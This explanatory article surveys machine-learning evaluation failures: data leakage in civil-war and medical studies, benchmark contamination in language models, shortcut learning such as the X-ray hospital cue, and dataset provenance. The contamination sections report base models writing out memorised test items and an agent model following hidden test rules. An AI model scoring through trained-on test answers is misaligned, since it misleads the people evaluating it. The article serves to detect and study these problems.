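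Four of the 12 papers contained leakage, the same four that claimed complex models were superior. One filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which can leak information about the answer if the procedure uses the outcome column. Two others incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used features that were stand-ins for civil war. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, their advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC. This means that out of 100 pairs of one case with a war and one without, the complex model ranked 14 more pairs correctly than logistic regression before correction, and one more after.

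If four errors had fallen at random among 12 papers, the chance of their landing in those particular four would have been 1 in 495. More likely, the leaks produced the claims. Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage affected simple models too, but that complex models learned the false patterns more easily.

A more common weakness was comparing models without a significance test or measure of uncertainty, as nine of the 12 papers did. One of them reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of civil war, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that figure.

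### What each check misses

Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to complete a sheet of 21 questions about how they separated their data, whether their features are legitimate and how they chose their test set. They report that the sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers. However, a reader can't verify the answers without the code and data, so researchers also need checks they can run.

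Splitting the data by person stops a model from scoring well by recognising individuals. It doesn't stop the model from using the blood-pressure drugs, which reveal the answer for new patients too. It also misses unrecorded relationships, such as one patient registered under two IDs.

Splitting data by date means training on earlier cases and testing on later ones, as in a real forecast. However, old records may contain newer information. Rosset and colleagues met this problem when predicting which companies would buy IBM products. They could cut off the sales history at the end of 2006, but they had only the current versions of the companies' websites. Some sites mentioned WebSphere, an IBM product those companies had probably bought since then. They removed the obvious product names but could not rule out subtler traces of later purchases.

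Exact duplicates are easy to remove before splitting the data into training and test sets, but DataEval's *Data Leakage* warns that a byte-by-byte comparison will miss a cropped, rotated or recompressed copy of an image. Analysts can also create duplicates when they balance a dataset by copying examples of a rare class. If they do this before the split, copies of the same example can end up in both sets.

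To justify each feature, someone who knows the field has to check whether its value would be known, and would mean the same thing, when the model makes a real prediction. This check would have caught the drugs and the KDD Cup's ID numbers, but probably not the 117 image numbers, which looked like ordinary medical measurements but partly revealed where a patient's data came from.

To check whether a pipeline leaks test labels, the analyst shuffles the labels at random and reruns every step. Shuffling destroys any real link between the features and the outcome, so the score should fall to chance. If it stays well above chance over repeated shuffles, some step is passing test labels to the model. Ambroise and McLachlan's zero error on scrambled labels is an example of this failure.

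The rerun has to include the choice of features. If the analyst in the gene example shuffles the diagnoses only after choosing the 100 readings, those readings no longer match the shuffled diagnoses, so the error rises to about 50% and the faulty procedure appears sound.

Even a full rerun with shuffled labels misses leaks that are already in the data. Shuffling breaks the link between the drugs and high blood pressure along with all the legitimate links, so the score falls to chance and the analyst sees nothing wrong. The test misses leaks from the ID numbers for the same reason. It also misses duplicates that were in the original data, because shuffling often gives two copies of an example different labels. Shuffling also can't reveal an unrepresentative test set.

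A suspiciously good result is often the first sign of a leak. In the pneumonia contest, Rosset and colleagues changed one variable, the number of conditions on a patient's record, from a quantity to a set of categories, and the AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.88. They point out that such a large gain from a small change should make a modeller look for a leak.

### When the training text contains the test

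Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where people also post benchmark questions and answers. The presence of this benchmark material in the training text is called contamination. Outsiders usually can't see the training text, and even the developers may not know everything in it.

A developer with access to the text can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. This finds exact copies but can miss translations and rewordings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that overlap searches are less reliable on paraphrases and that no single method detects every type of contamination. A language model can compare meanings instead of words, but this takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on which model is used.

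Benchmark authors can make the search easier by adding a canary string, a long random code, to every file. Developers can then exclude any document that contains the code. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a document that included it. The method fails when someone copies the questions without the code, and it relies on developers to filter their data.

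Oren and colleagues devised a test for outsiders that uses the order of the questions. The order in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the file should find it no more probable than any other order. The tester calculates the probability that the model assigns to the questions in their published order, and then does the same for *m* random orders. If *b* of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

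p = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *m*).

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 99 random orders, p = 1/100 = 0.01. A model not trained on the file would produce such a result at most 1% of the time. Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale* that the test guarantees its false-positive rate exactly, which few other methods do. But the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, and the test can miss a model that was trained on the questions in a different order or on only a few of them. It also gives false alarms if the published order follows a pattern, such as easy to hard.

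A twin test checks for test answers in the training data by comparing models' scores on an existing benchmark with their scores on new questions written to resemble it as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a twin of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Some families of models did worse on the new questions, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

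A twin test can also detect reworded test questions that a text search would miss, but a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. DataEval cites a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues followed the original protocol to build a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models. DataEval attributes the drop to a difference between the two sets of photographs, not to leaked answers.

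MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo released in October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with overfitting to the original tasks, but the changes may also have made some tasks harder. Qin and colleagues also distinguish training a model on the test items from tuning it towards a benchmark's style, which can cause such a drop.

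### How reliable the detectors are

Researchers can check a contamination detector on models whose training data are public. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) used 11 such models to measure how well each detector separated datasets the model had trained on from those it had not. Min-K%, a widely used method based on the words to which a model assigns the lowest probability, had an AUC of only 0.60. Three earlier methods that need only the model's written output scored between 0.56 and 0.73.

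Lau and colleagues' own method scored 0.95, also using only written output. The model predicts the next word of a passage twice, once with similar passages from the same dataset placed before it and once without them. The extra passages tend to improve predictions on new text, but on text from the training data they tend to disrupt predictions that were already right. In one patent from a model's training data, the extra passages corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. In a 2025 patent that was not in the training data, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

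The 0.95 may overstate how well the method works, because the unseen datasets all dated from after the models' training and the method could partly be separating old text from new. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they describe their results on commercial models as mainly exploratory. The 0.95 also applies to whole datasets, not individual questions.

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested a different detector, which looks for models that give nearly the same answer every time. Sela trained small models on benchmark questions and found that the detector did no better than chance in most conditions. Simpler methods, including Min-K%, did better wherever any method worked. This may be compatible with Min-K%'s poor result in Lau and colleagues' study, because Sela gave the models extra training on the test questions, whereas a document may appear only once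 in a model's original training, which leaves a fainter trace.

Contamination is even harder to detect when test questions have been reworded. In *DVD* (2026), models trained only on altered versions of test questions had significantly inflated scores, and widely used detectors failed to identify the contamination reliably. A negative result from any of these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

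### Models that write out the test

A positive result can be much more convincing, as Qin and colleagues showed in November 2026. They studied four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Testers usually show such a model a few solved examples followed by a new question. Qin and colleagues let the models keep writing after answering, and compared the extra text with the rest of the benchmark.

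Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write the next test questions in their original order, with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it reproduced 96% of the problems and their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example" as "examble". Qin and colleagues counted a match only if the output included the question, any answer options and the reference answer.

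They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced item as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval items reproduced | Original average | Average with reproduced items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

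ERNIE falls from first place to last. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it does not prove that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because it might have solved many of the reproduced problems without having trained on them. On GSM8K, ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of the questions, and its score fell from 91.21 to 17.21 when those were counted as wrong. It had therefore answered about 92% of the reproduced questions correctly and about 86% of the others. The gap could be small because contamination added little, or because ERNIE had also trained on the other questions but did not reproduce them during the experiment.

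A model can reproduce a test item exactly without having trained on it. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a benchmark made of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. Given one sentence, a model can write the other, so Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage.

Qin and colleagues also looked for traces of hidden tests in Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model that works as an agent. One task on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four vocal ranges from the hidden test. Music textbooks contain such ranges, so one case could be a coincidence. But an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's answers on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. In an earlier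 study, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the hidden rule.

### How much exposure raises a score

To measure the effect of contamination, a researcher needs to know how the same model would have scored without it. Singh set up an experiment to find this out, using 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible values to insert in a program. The correct value depended on an invented fact that nobody could work out from the task, so a model without that fact would guess correctly 25% of the time.

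Singh then trained two add-on modules for each model and type of task, one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest. Singh repeated each training record 32 times. Every task therefore had one score from a module trained on its answer and one from a module that wasn't.

| Model | Task language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
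| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

Rewording the tasks hardly changed the gains, which ranged from 3.21 to 10.31 points. When Singh changed their structure but kept the underlying problem, the gains were still 2.80 to 5.60 points. This is another reason not to rely on searches for exact copies.

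Subtracting these gains from other models' scores would not be a sound correction. Singh's models started at chance and could gain up to 75 points, whereas a model that already solves 90% of a benchmark can gain at most 10. The effect also varied more than threefold between his four cases, and might have differed with another number of repetitions.

### Whether the effect fades

The effects of contamination early in training may not last. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into the training text of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They varied how often the questions were repeated, up to 144 times, and how much text the models trained on, up to 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

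The result depended on how much other text the model trained on. Bordt and colleagues compared this amount with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which recommend roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. At this ratio, even minor contamination raised scores. Beyond five times the ratio, or about 700 billion tokens for a model of that size, models could forget even questions that had appeared 144 times in their training data. Many modern models train on at least that much text.

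*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) largely confirmed the finding. Most of the effect again faded with further training, but a statistically significant advantage remained for questions repeated 144 times. The paper suggests that this advantage came from differences between the groups of questions, not from contamination.

The released version of ERNIE could still write out more than 80% of the items in three test sets, so models do not always forget test questions. Qin and colleagues did not determine when ERNIE was trained on them. Bordt and colleagues' result depends on a large amount of other text following the test questions, so it is weak evidence that a model will forget questions that a developer adds near the end of training or afterwards.

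### Keeping the test private

The surest protection is to test a model on questions that could not have been in its training data. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, regularly add recent questions. Others keep their questions private. Questions from benchmarks that reuse public material are more likely to appear in training data. In 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that models had been trained on some of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

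A private test can still leak through its scores. If a team tests 50 versions of a model on the same private questions and keeps the best, it has selected partly for luck on those questions, even if nobody on the team has read them. DataEval recommends limiting how often anyone may use a test set and replacing the questions periodically. Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking the questions and answer key for mistakes.

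## Models that are right for the wrong reason, 2016 to 2026

A model can do well for the wrong reason even on a test set properly separated from its training data, because the two sets usually come from the same source and share its quirks. To show this, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad model in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It learned to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten of the students said they trusted the model.

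The snow is a shortcut rather than leakage, because new photographs also include the background. A model that uses snow to identify wolves will mislabel a husky photographed in snow.

### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. They trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with no patient's images in both the training and test sets. They then tested it on new patients from both places and on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

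| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model scored better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone. This is possible because the AUC compares every pneumonia image with every image without pneumonia. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, so in about 73% of those pairs the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A model that recognises the hospital gets all of these pairs right. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

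Zech and colleagues trained a model to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but the model could identify the hospital from most individual regions of an image.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in rates caused the problem by drawing groups of 20,000 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate but with the cases split differently between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is hard to explain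 without the shortcut.

### Answering after reading half the question

Another case from 2018 involved natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. To build a dataset called SNLI, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of a false one.

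Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labelled 67% of the test sentences correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. The workers' habits made this possible. They often made a sentence false by adding "nobody" or saying that someone was asleep, and they made it true by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with "animal", a replacement also used in the instructions.

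Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets. On six of them, their model did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which read both sentences, scored 80.6%. On the other four datasets, the model gave the most common label every time. This is only weak evidence that those four contain no patterns that give away the label, because a better classifier might have found some.

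Gururangan and colleagues also split the SNLI test questions into those that their classifier got right from the hypothesis alone and those it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may be because the second group was harder anyway, but the systems had clearly benefited from the crowd workers' writing habits.

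Such sentences contain similar clues when language models write them. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could again do well without seeing the first sentence. Classifiers trained on sentences from one language model also did better on sentences from another model than on sentences written by people, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns.

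### Taking things away and changing them

The check on SNLI is called a partial-input baseline. The tester removes the part of the input that should matter, trains or prompts a model on the rest, and compares its accuracy with guessing and with the full-input score. If accuracy remains high, a model can pass the test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that this does not prove a model given the full input ignores the part that was removed.

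The opposite check is to remove the suspected shortcut and see whether accuracy falls. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives a small example. In one science question, the options for best demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A Gemini model that saw only the options chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

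This check works only if the tester removes the whole shortcut. If the tester covered just the metal tokens in the X-rays, the model could still identify the hospital from the rest of the image, so an unchanged score would be little evidence that the model wasn't relying on the hospital.

A third method changes the correct answer but keeps the shortcut. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked the experts who build a dataset to make small edits to its test examples. One example pairs photographs with the statement that two similar dogs are face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three" makes the statement false and leaves almost every other word unchanged. A model that relies on one of the unchanged words will give the same answer both times, so it gets one version wrong.

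Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets, which contain edited versions of test examples, for ten datasets. Models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues count a model as consistent only if it answers every version of an example correctly. For many of the datasets, roughly 1,000 edited examples took about a week of one person's work. They advise against using a model to choose the edits, because the set would reflect that model's weaknesses. Contrast sets can reveal a model's faults but can't show that it has none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

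### How 90% accuracy can hide a useless model

Zech and colleagues mention another possible shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube in the chest, so the tube appears in many X-rays of collapsed lungs. In a made-up example, a model has learned only to detect tubes, and a hospital tests it on 1,000 scans.

| Group | Scans | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 320 | 320 | 100% |
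| Collapsed lung, no tube | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 580 | 580 | 100% |
| All scans | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The model is 90% accurate but misses every patient who still needs a diagnosis. Reporting results by diagnosis wouldn't reveal this, because the model finds 80% of the collapsed lungs and clears 97% of the other patients. The failure appears only when the hospital groups the scans by both diagnosis and whether the patient has a chest tube.

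A test also needs enough examples from small groups. If the test had included only ten untreated patients and a model had found six of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy in that group would be about 26% to 88%.

Testing at a new site can expose a shortcut that works only at the old one, as it did in Indiana. But hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so this model would score well again at a second hospital with a similar mix of patients. Accuracy alone could mislead even at a very different site. In an emergency department where 100 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung and none has a tube yet, the model would classify every patient as healthy and again be 90% accurate.

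A model can score lower at a new site because the data there was labeled differently, rather than because the model relied on a shortcut. Mount Sinai's labels included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, while the other hospitals' labels were stricter.

### Repairing the training data

The most direct fix is rebalancing: adding or dropping examples until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In the invented hospital, this would make tubes equally common among patients with and without collapsed lungs. *When More is Less* (2023) tested rebalancing by equalising disease rates between pairs of hospital datasets. Rebalancing often improved results for the worst-served group, but not always, partly because dropping examples left less data to learn from.

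Weighting the worst group avoids throwing data away. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a model can neglect a rare group at little cost. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised

max over groups *g* of *L*(*g*),

where *L*(*g*) is the model's average error on group *g*. They tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary model was 97.3% accurate on average and 60.0% accurate on its worst group.

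Changing the objective raised accuracy on the worst group to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on a dataset of celebrity faces. The networks were large enough to fit every training example, so even the worst group had almost no training error left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on the faces. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 93.2%, a reasonable trade-off if the rare cases matter.

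Both repairs require someone to identify the shortcut and record it for every example. The method in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and colleagues, 2020) also requires this. It trains a model to ignore whether the X-ray beam entered the patient from the front or the back. The resulting model did better at outside hospitals than a standard model, but it could still use any other shortcut in the images.

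Filtering needs no name for the shortcut. AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, works in rounds:

1. Split the data at random many times, training a simple classifier on one part and testing it on the other.
2. For each example, calculate how often the classifiers that had not trained on it predicted its label.
3. Remove the most predictable examples and repeat.

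AFLite cut SNLI from about 550,000 training examples to 182,000, and a leading model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. Training on the smaller set raised a model's accuracy from 28.2% to 46.3% on one set of sentence pairs built to defeat word-matching, but lowered it slightly on some other tests, for instance from 72.6% to 69.9% on questions about who did what to whom.

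A filter can also create a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a builder removes every false sentence containing "no", the word will then signal that a sentence is not false. Some examples are also easy for good reasons, such as those that rely on a dog being an animal. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) similarly argues that too little rebalancing leaves shortcuts in place and too much discards meaningful signal.

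Filtering also doesn't remove every shortcut that no one has identified. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. The filtering removed many questions that models could answer from the endings alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on just the endings, and it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

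### Image tests without the images

By 2017 several groups had found that systems for answering questions about pictures relied heavily on patterns in the questions. Much newer models and tests have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average, and they often described images they had never received.

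That percentage overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 75% with the scans and guessed at random without them would still score about 50%, so it would appear to keep two-thirds of its accuracy.

In a more convincing experiment, they trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On a held-out test, it beat all the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model couldn't process images, it must have inferred answers from the wording and structure of the questions.

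A model's score without the image also depends on how the tester removes it. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without saying so. Many benchmark builders screen questions with that same instruction to guess, so they may miss some that a model can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues propose dropping every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so many of the dropped questions may have needed the image. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images,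 below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, probably because the filter had kept questions whose wording pointed the model towards a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

Knowing why a model can answer questions without seeing the images or video helps in choosing how to fix a benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used cross-validation to train and test a text-only model on each benchmark's own questions. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, this training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. The test had obvious patterns, such as 2 being the answer to more than half of its counting questions. On MMMU, a college-level test, the same training added almost nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice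 questions correctly without the images. It was probably using general knowledge, and rearranging the answers would not prevent that.

Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions, using filters written for each question type. For one model trained on similar questions, the advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. The team released the remaining questions as a separate test because they no longer measured the same mix of skills.

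Some 2026 benchmarks do depend on their images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the picture and 5% to 9% without it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna's score fell from 88.4% to 54.3% when the images were removed. An average score can still hide flawed tasks, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found. Without images, accuracy fell by up to 60 points on some tasks but barely changed on others, and one model scored 100% on a multiple-choice task because the layout of the answers never varied.

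### Multiple-choice tests without the questions

Chandak and colleagues also trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used four-option test of academic knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%. A language model had written many of the extra wrong answers, and they were apparently easy to tell from the right ones.

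Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone may not stop a stronger model from answering many of the rest the same way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped each question it got right at least five times. When shown only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance, and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

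Ovcharov had to rule out the possibility that high blind scores came from a habit of favoring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected from guessing, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. He calculated the score each model would get from this habit alone by multiplying the share of its answers at each position by the share of correct answers there, then adding the four products. The result was 28.7% for Llama and 25.0% for GPT-5.6, so Llama's actual score was half a percentage point higher than its habit would produce, and GPT-5.6's was 26.5 points higher.

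One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one says "various everyday transactions", which isn't a phrase in the law. Someone who knows Ukraine's civil code could reject that option without reading the question, which takes legal knowledge but not the ability to apply it to a case.

Balepur and colleagues argue that such success isn't always a flaw. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions correctly from the options alone. The reasoning that several models wrote out showed some shortcuts, but more often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% if it answered wrongly. The researchers treat the written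 reasoning as soft evidence because it may not reflect how a model reached its answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, separates shortcuts from sound reasoning by flagging a question only if models answer it correctly without seeing it and also guess the wrong question.

Better answer options can make it harder for a model to pick the right answer without seeing the question. Ovcharov found no blind advantage on LEXam, a law test whose options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes mixing each question's options with plausible answers to neighbouring questions, so that the right answer stands out less.

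Testers can also remove the answer options from multiple-choice questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this with 2,576 medical questions, and the average accuracy of twelve models fell by 31.3 points. Shortcuts don't account for the whole drop, because a list of options also helps a doctor who half remembers the answer. Larger models led smaller ones from the same company by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them, so the multiple-choice format had hidden part of the difference.

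To grade written answers, Chandak and colleagues gave a second language model the reference answer and asked only whether the response matched it. On difficult mathematics problems, its verdicts agreed with those of a rule-based checker at 0.97, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple-choice results agreed with the checker at only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without the options. The method works only for questions specific enough to have one correct answer, and many multiple-choice questions are not that specific once the options are removed.

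## Where data came from and whether it was tampered with, 2018 to 2026

The X-rays in the pneumonia study came from patients at named hospitals, so when the model did worse in Indiana, the researchers could compare hospitals and find out why. Users of many public datasets can't do this, because the data has no provenance, meaning a documented history of who collected it, when, where, how and why.

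*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard way to record a dataset's history. Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet with each part, listing its test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to do the same, and wrote seven groups of questions for them to answer.

| Group | Examples of what it asks |
|---|---|
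| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | Is it a sample of something larger? Does it contain errors or duplicates? |
| Collection | How and when did the creators get the data? Did the people in it consent? |
| Preparation and labelling | What did the creators change, and did they keep the raw data? |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? |
| Distribution | Under what licence can others use it? |
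| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how will users hear about corrections? |

An early draft of the datasheet had a separate group of questions on law and ethics. Product teams tended to skip those questions when they appeared together, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other groups. They also advised against filling in datasheets automatically, because they wanted dataset creators to think about the answers while they could still change how they collected the data.

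Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. Its creator can lie or unknowingly repeat someone else's mistake. But if a datasheet names the hospital and year the data came from, other people can check with the hospital. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no organisation should admit a training dataset to its registry without a datasheet.

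### What routine checks can find

Most teams also run automatic checks on the data itself. Dong, Sahri and Palpanas, in *Data Quality Awareness*, a survey from June 2026, describe checks for missing values, impossible values, broken rules and inconsistent duplicates. Tools such as Deequ can run them on terabytes of data. In a table of hospital patients, the usual checks would find faults like these:

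| Check | A fault it would find |
|---|---|
| Format | A date in the age column |
| Range | A patient aged 430 |
| Rules between columns | A discharge date before the admission date |
| Missing values | A clinic that stopped recording blood pressure in March |
| Duplicates | One patient entered twice |
| Comparison with the previous version | A jump in the share of smokers from 20% to 60% |
| File hash | Any change to the file since its publisher calculated the hash |

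A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different code, so a user can tell whether a download matches the file the publisher released.

*Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of Gait Mat and Multisensor Biomechanical Features*, an audit of a public dataset on knee arthritis, found one set of insole readings filed under two opposite classes, so at least one of the labels had to be wrong. The checking method affects which faults an audit finds. *From benchmark to user*, which audited a prototype that screens for oral disease, found duplicates across the training, validation and test sets that a comparison of filenames had missed.

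Invented data can pass every check in the table. A short program could generate records for 5,000 patients aged 18 to 90, give the older ones more strokes, and save the records in the right format with nothing missing. The hash would also match, because a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since its publisher computed the hash.

To find out whether records are true, someone has to compare them with their source. *A de-identified inpatient clinical pathway dataset* checked its published files against the original administrative records. People without access to those records can't repeat the comparison, which is why a dataset's stated origin matters so much.

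### Two Kaggle datasets and 125 medical studies

Kaggle, a website owned by Google, hosts more than 550,000 datasets uploaded by its users. Alexander Gibson, a PhD student in Brisbane, was looking there for data to build medical prediction models when he noticed that he couldn't find out where some of it had come from. Gibson, White and colleagues investigated two popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (*BMC Medicine*, June 2026).

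They assessed each dataset on nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. Neither dataset came with any information on when, where, why or how it was collected. Gibson's university, QUT (2026), reported a score of 0 out of 9.

Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. A routine check would have caught the duplicates but treated the scarcity of missing values as a sign of quality. That scarcity was suspicious, because real medical records nearly always have gaps where patients missed appointments or doctors skipped tests.

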